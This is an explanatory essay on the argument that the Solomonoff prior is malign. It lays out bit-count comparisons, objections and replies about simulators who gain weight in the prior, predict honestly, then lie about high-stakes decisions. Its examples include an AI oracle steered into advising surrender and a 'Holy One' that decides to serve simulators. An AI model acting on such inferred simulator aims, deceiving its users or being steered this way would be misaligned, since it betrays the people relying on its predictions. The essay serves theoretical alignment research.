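| What has to be specified | Direct hypothesis | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| The laws and starting state | 500 | 500 |
| The location of the camera | 400 | – |
| The output rule the simulators write to | – | 60 |
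| The decision to influence the prior | – | 10 |
| The choice of this camera as the target | – | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 720 |

The simulators' hypothesis is 180 bits shorter, so the odds in its favour are 2^180 to 1, or about 10^54 to 1. The camera's record won't change these odds as long as both hypotheses predict it correctly.

The last two penalties come from probabilities, not from instructions in the program. A universe with chance events needs further coin tosses as input, and only some sequences of tosses lead to a civilisation that chooses this strategy and this target. If the chance of choosing the strategy is 1/1,024, this reduces the weight as much as adding 10 bits to the program would.

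The simulators lead because of the anthropic update. The direct program needs 400 bits to find the camera, and the simulators need 150 to choose it, a difference of 250. Their output rule and their decision to use this strategy take 70 bits, which leaves the lead of 180. The direct program has to specify the camera's location because the learner's hypotheses describe its own stream of observations, without representing the learner as part of the world.

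A smaller anthropic update would reverse the result. If the simulators saved only the 50 bits of Christiano's illustration, choosing the camera would take 350 bits and their total would be 920, or 20 more than the direct hypothesis. They would be further behind with the 30 to 40 bits implied by Xu's guesses. Neither figure is conclusive, because Christiano's is only an example and Xu's leaves out the saving from ignoring places within a universe where nobody uses the prior. But the simulators must save more than 70 bits to come out ahead in this example, and nobody has derived a saving that large.

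Simulators in a universe with simpler laws than ours can have a smaller lead, because they have to choose our universe as well as our camera. Suppose their own laws take only 100 bits, and targeting important decisions still saves them 250 bits on our universe and camera together. Choosing both would then take 900 − 250 = 650 bits. Adding 100 for their own laws and 70 for the output rule and the strategy gives 820, so their lead would shrink from 180 bits to 80. In general, the simulators win if the anthropic update saves more bits than it takes to specify the simulators themselves.

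### How short a universe with agents could be

Xu estimates the length of a program for the simulators' universe using Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented the game in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the lowest figure, reasoning that simulators would concentrate on users whose universal machine allows an especially short program for the simulators' universe.

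The game also needs a starting pattern. An 8-by-8 square of cells takes 64 bits, or 8 bytes, and Xu thinks some pattern of that size could develop into intelligent life. An output rule such as "read this cell every so many steps" might take 2 more bytes. The total is about 16 bytes, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for a universe with agents.

The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. Xu notes that a pattern of 10 live cells can grow forever in the Game of Life and that a pattern of 12 can copy itself in HighLife, a variant. Growth and copying fall far short of intelligence, and Xu disclaims any expertise on the subject.

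The range is too wide to show whether the simulators dominate. If their universe takes sixteen bytes, or 128 bits, to specify, adding 10 bits for the choice of strategy gives 138 bits. That is 112 bits less than the invented anthropic update of 250, so the simulators would lead. If their universe takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, they would be thousands of bits behind. A sixteen-byte universe also has a weight of about 3 × 10^(−39), far below Christiano's one in a billion. The two figures measure different things, since Christiano's covers all universes with simulators together and leaves out the uninteresting programs, but the gap gives some idea of how uncertain these estimates are.

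Xu compares the 10 to 1,000 bytes for specifying a universe with agents to the data that the user would give the prior before an important decision. These data have to show that someone is using the Solomonoff prior, on a particular universal machine, for a decision that matters. Xu estimates that this would take at least a megabyte (about a million bytes). Any program that still fits the data would then be at least that long, so specifying a universe with agents would take up a tiny part of it. The rest could specify further properties that make the agents more likely to target this decision.

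The megabyte of data supports the argument less than it appears to. A megabyte of raw data may have a much shorter description, as the digits of π do. If the data do contain a million bytes of irreducible detail, both the direct program and the simulators have to supply it, so it doesn't affect the odds between the two hypotheses. The argument depends on how many fewer bits the simulators need to specify the camera's location, and the size of the record doesn't determine that.

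### A planet and a trillion copies

The cryptographer Wei Dai proposed a version that relies less on the simulators finding a simple place to write. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes it in full. In his thought experiment, people in one universe, Predictoria, use the prior, while a civilisation in another, Adversaria, has colonised everything it can reach. Both universes have the same laws P but may have different starting states. The civilisation builds a trillion physical copies of the planet in Predictoria, with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments.

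The program for the real planet has a length of about

K(P) + K(Predictoria's start, given P) + K(the planet's location, given the rest)

and the program for one of the copies has a length of about

K(P) + K(Adversaria's start, given P) + K(the copy's location, given the rest)

The laws take the same number of bits to specify in both, and the starting states should take about the same number. Adversaria's technology and plans require no extra bits, because they develop from its starting state. If each copy's location also takes about as many bits as the planet's, one copy has about as much weight as the real planet, and all the copies together have a trillion times as much. A trillion is about 2^40, so the simulators have an advantage of about 40 bits.

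Wei Dai adds the condition that civilisations like Adversaria must not be much rarer, by total weight, than civilisations like Predictoria. If only one civilisation in a million built such copies, the simulators would lose 20 bits and their lead would fall to a factor of a million.

The result also depends on how many bits it takes to specify a copy's location. The weights of all locations in a universe add up to at most 1, so building more copies can't raise their total weight without limit. If the copies' locations take on average 40 more bits to specify than the real planet's, the trillionfold advantage disappears. This could happen because the copies appear late in Adversaria's history, and late times may take many bits to specify.

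*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* frames the question as whether Adversaria's laws take more bits to specify than the planet's location in Predictoria. The essay starts out sceptical because Adversaria must specify the planet too, but then concedes that most of the location takes no extra bits, since Adversaria's simulators only care about decision-makers. It finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, though its author still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

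Wei Dai argues that a long history without interference need not refute Adversaria. Each time a crucial moment passes undisturbed, the people in Predictoria can rule out the copies that were due to change at that moment. But the simulators can shut down a copy some time after interfering with it, and use the resources for a new copy that matches the undisturbed history so far. The total weight of the copies then need not fall as the record gets longer.

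But the simulators can't make every moment a likely time for interference. Each moment they choose needs a description, and there are fewer than 2^20 (about a million) descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so over a billion time steps, at most about one in a thousand can have one that short. Crucial moments therefore become rarer in the long run, though people might still have reason to fear interference for many years, especially around important decisions.

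### Accurate until a false prediction pays

Simulators who lied from the start would lose their weight before they could use it, so they have to predict the camera correctly until the decision they care about. Then they can write something false. Christiano expects some to keep predicting honestly, but thinks most would give up part of their weight for some purpose.

In the count above, the simulators' lead is 180 bits. If all of them make the same false prediction, the learner gives the true outcome a probability of about 2^(−180). When that outcome occurs, the learner loses about 180 bits at once and eliminates the hypotheses that made the false prediction. This is consistent with the prediction bound, which allows a total extra loss of up to 900 bits if the direct hypothesis is true. Under the bound, this is one mistake, regardless of the stakes of the decision.

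The simulators can spread their influence over many distorted predictions instead of relying on a single false one. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1, and they make the learner assign it 0.5, which is a large enough change to alter many decisions. If the event doesn't happen, they lose a factor of 0.9/0.5 to the direct hypothesis, or about 0.85 bits. With a lead of 180 bits, they could do this more than 200 times before losing the lead, even if the event never happened.

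In the discussion of Xu's essay, Christiano notes that the simulators could lie without being contradicted by data if they lied only about important decisions on which the user gets no feedback. For instance, if they predict that one of two options will be a disaster, the user will choose the other and never observe what the first would have led to. More data beforehand would not expose the simulators, since they can predict all of it correctly. Christiano accepts that the problem would not be important if users got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

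### Why the program contains no plan to deceive

A program that makes a million correct predictions and then a false one need not be longer than a program that is always correct. It would be longer if someone wrote the false prediction into the direct program, which would then need extra instructions for when to deviate and what to print instead. If these instructions took 50 bits, they would lower the program's weight by a factor of 2^50.

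The simulators' program has no such instructions. Xu points out that it contains the laws of a universe, a starting state and an output rule, and that the plan to deceive develops when the program runs. The simulators make good predictions to gain influence, and they lie for the same reason. Their program locates the same camera in a different way instead of adding to the direct program, so it may be shorter. Its universe must produce agents with suitable aims, and the count above includes 10 bits for that.

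A designer had to write the punishment into the dogmatic prior, which does little harm to a learner that only predicts. Simulators would arise without an outside designer, and they could choose when to mislead such a learner.

Choosing a more natural universal machine would remove the dogmatic environment but not necessarily the simulators. A different machine gives different universes short programs, and so gives more weight to different simulators. According to Xu, the argument requires only one universe with suitable agents that is simple relative to the other programs that predict the data equally well. It can hold even if most universes contain no life, or contain agents who have no interest in the Solomonoff prior.

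## The case that simulators could not steer its predictions

To control the Solomonoff prior, simulators have to know where in their universe to write, work out what data the prior's users will feed it, and want to spend resources on the project. Their programs also have to be shorter than any program that makes the same predictions without them. Critics have disputed each of these premises. Christiano has answered many of the objections, and one exchange narrowed the disagreement to a few estimates in bits.

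### An output tape that nobody inside can see

In 2021 Michael Cohen, who had designed the pessimistic agent with Hutter, argued that simulators could not know where to write. Cohen considers a Turing machine that reads random bits from an input tape, calculates on work tapes, and writes its predictions on an output tape. The simulators' universe exists on the work tapes. Because the machine never reads its output tape, the contents of that tape have no effect on the simulators' universe, and the simulators cannot discover them by experiment.

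The rules for writing output are also independent of the rules for the work tapes, which are the simulators' laws of physics. Cohen's example is a machine with 10 internal states that reads two work tapes and an input tape, each showing a 0 or a 1. That makes 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 possible situations. In each one the machine may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules, or about 10^38. Even simulators who know their physics perfectly have no reason to prefer one of these rules over another. However intelligent they are, their guess at the complete rule is right with probability 3^(−80), a penalty of about 127 bits.

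In the invented bit count for the camera, the direct program took 900 bits and the simulators took 720. The 720 included 60 bits for the output rule, which amounts to assuming that the simulators' best guess is right with probability 2^(−60). If guessing the rule takes 300 more bits, their total rises to 1,020, and they go from 180 bits ahead to 120 bits behind. The direct program then outweighs them by about 10^36 to 1. If guessing the rule took only 127 more bits, the simulators would still be 53 bits ahead.

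Cohen also argues that simulators should not choose simple locations for their output. Their program matters only if it is among the shortest programs that fit the data. If the data came from one simple cell, a much shorter program could probably produce them without simulating the rest of the universe. Simulators should therefore expect the output to depend on the most complex features of their world, such as the development of their society. Changing those features would take a lot of resources, and most other inhabitants would object.

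### The camera needs an output rule too

Christiano replies that the same objection applies to the camera. None of the 3^80 rules in Cohen's example reads a camera's recording, and a machine that did would need many more states. So some of the bits that Cohen adds to the simulators' total also belong in the direct program's. If 250 of the 300 extra bits specify things that the camera's rule must also specify, the direct program takes 1,150 bits and the simulators' total is again lower, by 130 bits.

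The simulators can also write for many rules at once, so they don't have to guess one complete rule. A million 80-bit rules together have about the same weight as one 60-bit rule.

Cohen objects that for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally probable machine writes a 0, so simulators can't make either symbol more likely. Christiano answers with an example in which the camera's record is 010…011 and the simulators want the user to expect a 1 next. They send out the whole record followed by a 1, using photons of one frequency for 0 and another for 1. If the output rule decodes the frequencies the wrong way round, the program prints a sequence that starts with 1, which contradicts the record, so Bayes' law eliminates the program. A wrong guess therefore wastes effort but doesn't produce the opposite prediction. Specifying the right decoding takes one bit, for the camera's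 program as well as for the simulators.

Cohen conceded that simulators know their output is probably simple relative to their world, and that writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere makes that string a little more likely to appear. But he still expected their control to be extremely imprecise. Christiano expects the rules that simulators can control to outweigh the rules that read cameras by a huge margin, though nobody has calculated either weight. The one disadvantage he sees for the simulators is that they live late in the history of a world with far more going on, so a rule has more to choose from.

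### Acting on a coin toss

Christiano's simulators save resources by acting on their plan with a probability of 1 per cent, at a penalty of about 7 bits. Cohen doubts that rational agents would behave like this. Someone who doesn't want a pair of shoes for $100 gains nothing by buying them with probability 1 per cent, because the chance of getting the shoes falls as much as the expected price. If the simulators also have to act on guesses about the output rule that they don't believe, then they are acting against their own judgement at every step, with a penalty of a few bits each time. The fact that they are intelligent agents would then explain little of the result.

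Christiano replies that influence, unlike the shoes in Cohen's comparison, is not proportional to the probability of acting, so simulators with a large lead lose almost no influence by acting rarely. The comparison would be apt if their lead were only 3 bits, because always acting would give them about 89 per cent of the prediction and acting 1 per cent of the time would give them about 7 per cent. The objection therefore matters only if the simulators' lead is small.

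### Whether lying would be suicide

Cohen also questions the simulators' motive for lying. Their own existence is the only thing they can observe that bears on the output tape. If they conclude that someone is running many programs and stopping each one when its output departs from the data, their existence suggests that their output has matched the data so far, without any effort by them. To survive, they should carry on as before, because a false prediction would end their universe. Cohen expects that far more of them would favor survival than would favor sacrificing their universe for one chance to mislead strangers.

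According to Christiano, nobody is running the programs that contain the simulators. The users of an uncomputable prior can only reason about what it contains, so they have no simulation to switch off. The same simulators also appear in infinitely many programs that differ only in their output rules, and they aim at rules that have not yet produced any output.

Christiano acknowledges that this reply raises a difficulty. If users only reason about the simulators, the simulators' actions are correlated with the users' predictions but don't cause them, and agents may disagree about whether such a correlation is a reason to act. If few agents think it is, the simulators get less weight, and if none do, the argument fails. Christiano considers the argument more robust in a version where the users simulate the early history of civilisations to see whether those civilisations commit to influencing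 the prior. A commitment then causally affects the users' beliefs.

### Targeting important decisions directly

The simulators' advantage comes from the anthropic update. Cohen points out that a program could gain the same advantage without any evolved agents, though Christiano had doubted that such a program would be short enough to compete. It would sample from the universal prior, restricted to sequences on which somebody bases an important decision. Christiano described this restriction in a few sentences, so encoding it may not take many bits. The program would make the same accurate predictions as the simulators but would contain no agents planning to lie later.

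In the invented count, this rival needs the same 500 bits for the laws of physics and 150 bits to pick the camera from all the important targets. The simulators need another 70 bits for their output rule and choice of strategy. The rival therefore has the shorter description if specifying how to recognise an important use of the prior takes fewer than 70 bits. The 400 bits for the camera's location do not affect this comparison.

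Cohen estimated the actual numbers as ranges, and was 50 per cent confident that the estimates would fall within them after an hour of further work. The ranges leave out the bits for choosing the camera, which both sides need.

| What has to be specified | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not begun before they appear | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
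| They decide to imitate data from important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to lie in the end | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for simulators | 96 | |
| A program that targets important decisions directly | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures, the program without agents leads by 66 bits. Cohen later lowered the figure for controlling the output from 40 bits to 25, which reduces the lead to 51 bits.

Christiano disputed the table's 15 and 5 bits for the simulators' decisions. They imply that only about one civilisation in a million tries to mislead anyone, which he found surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also proposed replacing the first three rows with a shorter route to the simulators, in which a program scans many universes for a pattern that agents would build as a signal and reads its output from there.

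Cohen agreed that scanning would save many bits, but thought that a test for deliberate signals and a test for important decisions would differ by only about 8 to 15 bits. Christiano thought the signals would be much easier to specify, because simulators can pick whatever pattern is simplest to search for, such as the most energetic events in their universe, while a program has no similarly easy way to recognise an important decision. The dispute depends on which test has the shorter program, and neither Cohen nor Christiano has written one.

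### Users of a prior that nobody can compute

In 2024 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist challenged the premise that simulators can find out what the prior's users will see. Agents inside a program can simulate only computable universes, so the people they study must be using a computable substitute for the Solomonoff prior. The simulators' behaviour affects the true prior, but it isn't clear that it affects the substitute. People who need answers in a reasonable time would probably choose a substitute that favours fast programs, and a program that has to simulate whole galaxies before it predicts anything is very slow.

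Even if the substitute does give the simulators some weight, there is a further problem, because it must then run the program that contains them, among others. A full simulation of the substitute's users therefore includes a copy of the simulators' own universe, which includes another simulation of the users, and so on. Each layer also contains much that is irrelevant to the prediction, so the copy runs more slowly than the original.

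Suppose the copy advances one step for every thousand steps of the original. After a billion steps of the original, the copy has reached step one million. If the simulators now see an output rule read a certain cell at that step, they needed to write in the cell 999 million steps ago. They might be able to infer what will happen before the simulation reaches it. nostalgebraist thinks this could work for finding the cell, since a cell that has been read once will probably be read again. Choosing the message would be much harder, because it requires forecasting another universe over an extremely long period.

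One commenter replied that influencing a procedure is often much easier than carrying it out. An expert advising a government alongside nine others can guess what will win its trust without building a copy of the government to experiment on. Simulators might likewise predict users of the prior from general knowledge about civilisations. The example shows that such shortcuts exist, but it doesn't show that any particular adviser will succeed, because the other nine can use them too.

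### How much an approximation can leave out

The same commenter suggested treating the simulators' approximation as if it were exact, as theorists often do with small errors. nostalgebraist answered that small errors are not always harmless. The equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 illustrates the problem. It has one solution, x = 1, when ε = 0, but when ε = 0.001 it has a solution near 1 and another near −1,001. The second solution moves further away as ε shrinks, so someone who sets ε to zero at the start will miss it. nostalgebraist's own example is the thin layer of slow air around an aeroplane's wing, which has a large effect on the forces on the wing.

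nostalgebraist suspects that the simulators' problem is of this kind because it refers to itself. If the simulators could use the exact prior, the prior inside their universe would be the same as the one outside, and a theorist would have to analyse it only once. An approximation contains simulators who use a coarser approximation, which contains simulators who use a coarser one still. Whether this series settles down, and to what, is unknown. nostalgebraist also doubts that any single program can approximate an uncomputable mixture closely enough for its errors to count as small.

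Chess programs are evidence that coarse reasoning at the deeper levels can be good enough. A player has to think about an opponent who is thinking about the player, and some programs handle this well by modeling both sides as moving at random after the first few moves. But playing games shows whether a chess program's shortcuts work, whereas simulators never learn whether their messages had any effect.

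Theorists can also model the loop exactly with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that Christiano helped to develop. It answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, and it answers randomly where no definite answer would be consistent. If a civilisation asks which bit it will write and then writes the opposite, the only consistent answer is a fair coin toss. A second commenter inferred that messages sent through the prior might be pure noise. The first replied that this happens only when the civilisation works against the prediction. If 2^100 messages are possible and only two are consistent with their own prediction, the oracle has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. The second commenter accepted that predictions can be informative here, but the definition does not determine which of the two messages the oracle will pick.

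Another way to avoid uncomputability is to change the prior. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* recommends limiting it to programs below a fixed length that finish within a fixed time, and says the usual bound on mistakes still holds. Users could then calculate the prior exactly. But running every program in the class takes longer than the time limit for any one program, so simulators in the class could not simulate these users step by step and would still need shortcuts.

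### Awkward channels, costs and rival simulators

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* answers several other objections. Some output rules might read places that simulators can't reach, just as most of our universe is too far away for humans ever to affect. Here too Xu gives Christiano's answer that the camera's rule has the same problem. Other rules might read a cell at every time step, faster than any machine could change it. Simulators could prepare their message in advance and broadcast it quickly, but if this is physically impossible, they would have to use the simplest channel they can control. These objections reduce the number of output rules that simulators could use, but they don't show that none are left.

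Studying other universes uses computing resources that the simulators could put towards other things they value, which weakens their motive to do it. Xu answers that the resources needed are roughly fixed, while the number of universes they could influence is large, and that civilisations with a lot of computing power might find it easy to simulate simpler universes.

In a discussion of an earlier list of objections, Christiano conceded that the simulators could fail if exact simulations of history took a great deal of computation and predicted noticeably better than rougher simulations that took little. Suppose a rougher simulation loses 0.001 bits per symbol to the direct program. Over 180,000 symbols it loses 180 bits, the simulators' entire lead in the invented count. The prior might then be harmless once it has enough real data. Christiano doesn't think this would protect people who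 only reason about the prior, since they can't tell whether a simulation is historically exact any better than the simulators can.

Simulators with different aims might also cancel each other out, and if they expected this, they might not try. But weight falls exponentially with program length, so the simulators in one simple universe may have more influence on a decision than those in all the others together. Xu adds that a hundred equally matched civilisations could each act with probability 1 per cent, so that each has a fair chance of getting its way and few of them waste effort on a contest. Christiano argues that if most simulators gave up, influence would become easy to gain again and some would return. He expects them to settle at a level where they still hold most of the weight.

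Even if the simulators' influences cancelled out, that would not make the learner's predictions accurate. If half the simulators give an event a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the learner predicts 0.5, whatever the true probability is.

Xu also considers precautions that users could take. If everyone realises that the prior is malign, nobody will use it for important decisions, and simulators will have nothing to gain. But simulators could still gain if some civilisation with enormous computing power starts to use a close approximation before noticing the danger. Users could instead use precise historical data to choose their universal machine. Simulators who couldn't reconstruct the data would not know which users favour their universe, and would lose that part of the anthropic update, 20 to 30 bits by Xu's guess. This precaution assumes that exact history is hard to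 simulate and that simulators in different universes don't coordinate.

The objection that a deceptive program must be longer than an honest one is stronger when hypotheses don't simulate whole universes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises this objection for a proposed AI system whose hypotheses are networks of causes and effects. Adding an agent to such a network would lengthen it and probably make its predictions worse. The paper calls for more research on the threat.

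### A real effect that need not dominate

Vlad Mikulik, who analysed Christiano's argument in 2018, accepts a weaker conclusion. The shortest program for a string may be one that simulates a reasoner who decides to print it, and that program then contributes most of the string's probability. Mikulik finds it very plausible that some strings are like this, but doubts that most are or that simulators fully dominate the prior.

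An example shows how both can be true. Suppose the shortest program for the true continuation of a record is 500 bits long. The shortest program for a false continuation is 1,000 bits long if it contains no agents, and 600 bits long if it contains a reasoner who wants to print that continuation. The reasoner makes the false continuation 2^400 times more probable, but it is still 2^100 times less probable than the true one, so the user never notices.

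Mikulik also doubts that simulators would have much motive to influence the true Solomonoff prior. Hardly anyone would use it to make a decision, and reasoners who know this have little reason to spend resources on trying, though some might do so by mistake.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, by Cole Wyeth, lists what the argument requires of Adversaria, the universe that contains the simulators in Wei Dai's version:

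- Its laws and starting state must be simple.
- It must evolve intelligent life, because if a program had to describe intelligence explicitly, it could locate the users more cheaply without Adversaria.
- Life must probably appear fairly early.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They must have enough computing power for a large number of simulations.
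- They may have to coordinate with similar civilisations, which is difficult if computable universes can't easily reason about one another.

Predictoria, where the users live, must be computable and preferably simple, and its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth thinks that even if all this holds, Adversaria starts without a drastic advantage and loses weight over time.

The number of conditions does not by itself seriously weaken the argument. If each of the six conditions on Adversaria held in only one universe in ten, independently of the others, together they would use up about 20 bits. That would leave 160 of the 180 bits in the camera example, and half of the 40 bits that a trillion copies of a planet provide. A condition would defeat the argument only if it were almost impossible to meet. The conditions on motive and on reasoning about other universes are the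 most likely to be that hard, since Cohen, nostalgebraist and Mikulik all found difficulties there.

Nobody has put the whole dispute into a formal model. None of the ten posts that abramdemski had listed in *Malign Prior Arguments* by February 2026 defines the users' approximation, the simulators' knowledge of it and the available output rules together. Some of the tools for such a model exist. Meulemans and colleagues construct universal priors over machines that can consult a reflective oracle, but they use them to study learners that predict one another, not simulators. One commenter on Wyeth's essay expects that a serious attempt to formalise Adversaria would fail at one of the listed obstacles, or at one nobody has noticed yet.

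## Whether belief in simulators is an error or a sound inference

If simulators overcome all these obstacles and get most of the weight in the Solomonoff prior, a learner that uses the prior will believe that agents in another universe are probably producing its data and may be about to change that data. Wyeth once thought that this belief would not be a mistake. David Matolcsi, who wrote about the argument in 2024, thinks that any reasoner who takes simulation seriously faces the same pressure toward this belief, whatever its prior. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, blames the form of the learner's hypotheses, which describe its own data rather than the world.

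### A forecast that may be correct

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why Wyeth originally denied that there was any attack. Wyeth saw the Solomonoff prior as a sound way of forming beliefs, so its probabilities should track reality. On this view, if a learner using the prior expects simulators to interfere, the people relying on that learner should expect this too.

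Suppose simulators have 90 per cent of the weight at some decision and intend to change the next observation. If the weights match how common each situation is, the observation changes in 90 per cent of the situations that fit the data, so a learner who predicts the change with probability 0.9 is well calibrated. The prediction fails only for learners outside a simulation, who can't tell that they are outside.

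This defence works only if the weights are right. One of Wyeth's readers described the situation as a trade between universes. Simulators reward the copies of an agent that do what they want. The agent outside the simulation reasons the same way, so it also complies, but it gets nothing. Suppose the agent gains 0.01 by complying inside a simulation and loses 1 by complying outside. It should comply only if the odds of being inside are above 100 to 1. If the correct odds are 10 to 1, it should refuse. But if the prior makes the description of the simulators' universe 10 bits too short, the agent puts the odds at 10,240 to 1 and complies.

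Wyeth answered that experience should correct a mistake about which universe the agent is in, for example when a promised reward fails to arrive. The reader replied that the correction may come too late, because the agent may already have done something irreversible. Wyeth also noted that threats can stay credible longer than promises, since simulators may carry them out only against agents who disobey. An agent that always obeys never learns whether the threat was real, just as the agent with the dogmatic prior never learns whether arm B is fatal.

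### An oracle in a crisis

Matolcsi's post, one of those that abramdemski lists, argues that the Solomonoff prior is not essential to the problem. In its example, humanity has an oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity is in conflict with neighbouring aliens and can go to war or give in to their demands. Humanity asks the oracle how likely its President is to approve of each choice ten years later. By any ordinary calculation, the President is more likely to approve of war, because humanity would win and the demands are unjust.

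The oracle then thinks about its own situation:

1. A simulation that contains only an oracle and its observations is cheap to run. For every real decision of this importance, there may be millions of simulated ones.
2. The oracle is therefore probably in a simulation.
3. A natural reason for running such simulations is to influence real oracles that reason in this way.
4. By working out which civilisations are likely to exist, the oracle can estimate what the simulators want. In the story, the aliens' values are more common than human ones, so the simulators probably favour the aliens.
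5. The simulators will therefore show it a disapproving President if humanity goes to war, and an approving one if humanity gives in.

Suppose the ordinary probabilities of approval are 0.9 for war and 0.2 for giving in, and there are a million simulated oracles for each real one. If all the simulators favour the aliens, the oracle gives war a probability of approval of about 0.0000009 and giving in about 0.9999992, so humanity gives in. The simulators have changed a real decision by running some short simulations, even though the oracle answered honestly.

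The most doubtful step is estimating what the simulators want. One reader objected that a simulation could contain anything, so being in one reveals nothing about its makers' values. Matolcsi replied that an AI with a lot of computing power could learn at least a little about them, and that this would be enough. If 51 per cent of simulators favour the aliens and 49 per cent favour humanity, the oracle's probabilities are about 0.51 for giving in and 0.49 for war. Matolcsi also thinks that simulators of every kind would like humanity to hand over power to an AI that works out what simulators want and provides it.

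Matolcsi finds two problems with humanity's use of the oracle. The first is that the oracle and the people it advises are in different positions. A farmer on the border could object that nobody would simulate a farmer's life in such detail just to influence an oracle. For the farmer, it is more likely that the world is real or completely simulated. The oracle has only its own observations to go on, so it has to consider that the farmer may not exist.

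Matolcsi thinks humanity's more important mistake was to ask for a probability when it should have considered what was at stake. Suppose the real decision affects a trillion units of whatever humanity values, and each short simulation contains one unit. All million simulations together then contain a millionth of what the real decision affects. War is worth about 0.9 trillion units and giving in about 0.2 trillion, so an adviser who weighs the stakes recommends war while still 99.9999 per cent sure of being in a simulation.

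Matolcsi also applies this to everyday life. While writing about simulations, Matolcsi thought it likely that the writing was taking place in a short simulation, which might end with a message of thanks in the sky. Matolcsi would still refuse a $100 bet on seeing the message, because money is worth little in a simulation that is about to end. On this view, belief in simulators can be a sound inference about what one will observe but a bad basis for decisions.

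If the universe is infinite, there are infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so their ratio is undefined. The Solomonoff prior makes the totals finite by giving each oracle less weight the more bits it takes to describe its universe and its place there. Simulators then don't need to run many copies, because one copy that takes 20 fewer bits to describe has about as much weight as a million others.

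In the general version, the simulators can live in a universe like ours and the oracle only has to make reasonable guesses. Cohen's objection about the output tape and nostalgebraist's about uncomputability are therefore much weaker against it. But the general version requires simulated oracles to far outnumber real ones. Matolcsi supports this mainly by arguing that they would be useful and take few resources to make, which doesn't show that anyone makes them.

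### The Holy One and the milkmaid

In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy agreed that the problem extends beyond the Solomonoff prior but proposed a narrower cause than Matolcsi's, namely that the learner is Cartesian. A Cartesian learner's hypotheses describe its own stream of observations and do not represent the learner as part of the world. The name comes from René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from matter.

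Kosoy illustrates the problem with a story in which seven wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence, the Holy One, to save their world. The Holy One wants to help and soon understands the world's laws well enough to do so. But it also wants to explain why it is the Holy One rather than a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. It studies which simple universes produce civilisations and what those civilisations want, a subject Kosoy calls metacosmology. It finds that many of them would simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view in order to influence the Holy One. The simulation hypothesis explains none of the world's laws particularly well, but it explains very well why the observer is the Holy One, so the Holy One decides to serve the simulators.

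According to Kosoy, three conditions produce this result:

- The learner favours simple explanations.
- The learner is Cartesian.
- The learner reasons well enough to work out metacosmology.

Every powerful learner has to favour simple explanations, and a defence that relies on learners reasoning poorly would fail as they improve. Kosoy concludes that a robust defence probably requires a learner that is not Cartesian.

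The earlier bit counts, 900 for the direct program and 720 for the simulator hypothesis, show how much this could matter. If hypotheses only had to describe the world, the direct program wouldn't need the 400 bits for the camera's location, and the simulator hypothesis wouldn't need the 210 bits for the simulators' output rule and their choice of camera. The direct program would then take 500 bits and the simulator hypothesis 510, so the simulator hypothesis would go from 180 bits shorter to 10 bits longer.

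Christiano agreed that removing output rules would take away one of the simulators' advantages, but doubted this would solve the problem, because simulators also gain by concentrating on influential decisions. Kosoy asked in return what simulators could explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis could not.

Even a partial improvement could help, because a learner can refuse to act when hypotheses with significant probability disagree, much as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does. Christiano estimated that such methods work only if the true hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the simulators', which would give it a probability of about one in a billion. In the invented count, the true hypothesis is 180 bits behind for a Cartesian learner and slightly ahead for the other kind.

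A Cartesian learner might come to see itself as part of the world without any change to its design. Kosoy suggests that it could find a hypothesis containing an agent who reasons impartially about physics, and then rely on that agent's predictions. But that agent would have its own aims, so the learner might only replace one source of manipulation with another.

### Surprise at being inside a robot

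Wyeth moved towards Kosoy's view in 2025, after talking to Kosoy, Sam Eisenstat and others at a conference. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains that a Solomonoff learner has no built-in expectation that an agent or a computer is making its predictions. From its point of view, the data could as easily have come from inside a star. Yet anything that makes inferences about our universe is presumably part of it. Wyeth thinks this false assumption about where the data comes from should alone have made people expect that somebody could exploit the prior.

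A learner who assumed that its data came from an important use of the prior would not have to rule out stars and dust clouds. The direct program would then need only 150 bits to pick this camera from the other important uses, the same number the simulators need. The table compares this learner with the other two.

| What the learner has to explain | Direct hypothesis | Simulators | Shorter hypothesis |
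|---|---|---|---|
| Why its data come from this camera and not from any other place | 900 | 720 | Simulators, by 180 bits |
| Why its data come from this camera and not from another important use of the prior | 650 | 720 | Direct, by 70 bits |
| Only what the world is like | 500 | 510 | Direct, by 10 bits |

Wei Dai's version of the argument, in which simulators build a trillion copies of a planet, still applies to the learner in the second row. Every copy contains people who use the prior for important decisions, so the learner has no reason to favour the original, and the simulators keep their advantage of about 40 bits. Matolcsi's oracle has the same problem. It knows that it is an oracle facing an important decision, but most such oracles are simulated.

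Wyeth compares the simulators' argument with one that might persuade a Cartesian dualist, who believes that mind and matter are separate, to believe in God. Wyeth summarizes the dualist's argument as "I think, therefore God exists." It starts from the premise that it seems unlikely you would be a conscious being and not a rock. Perhaps, then, a conscious being created the universe and takes a personal interest in you because you are alike. The argument concludes that you should find out what this being wants, or it may punish you by overturning the natural order.

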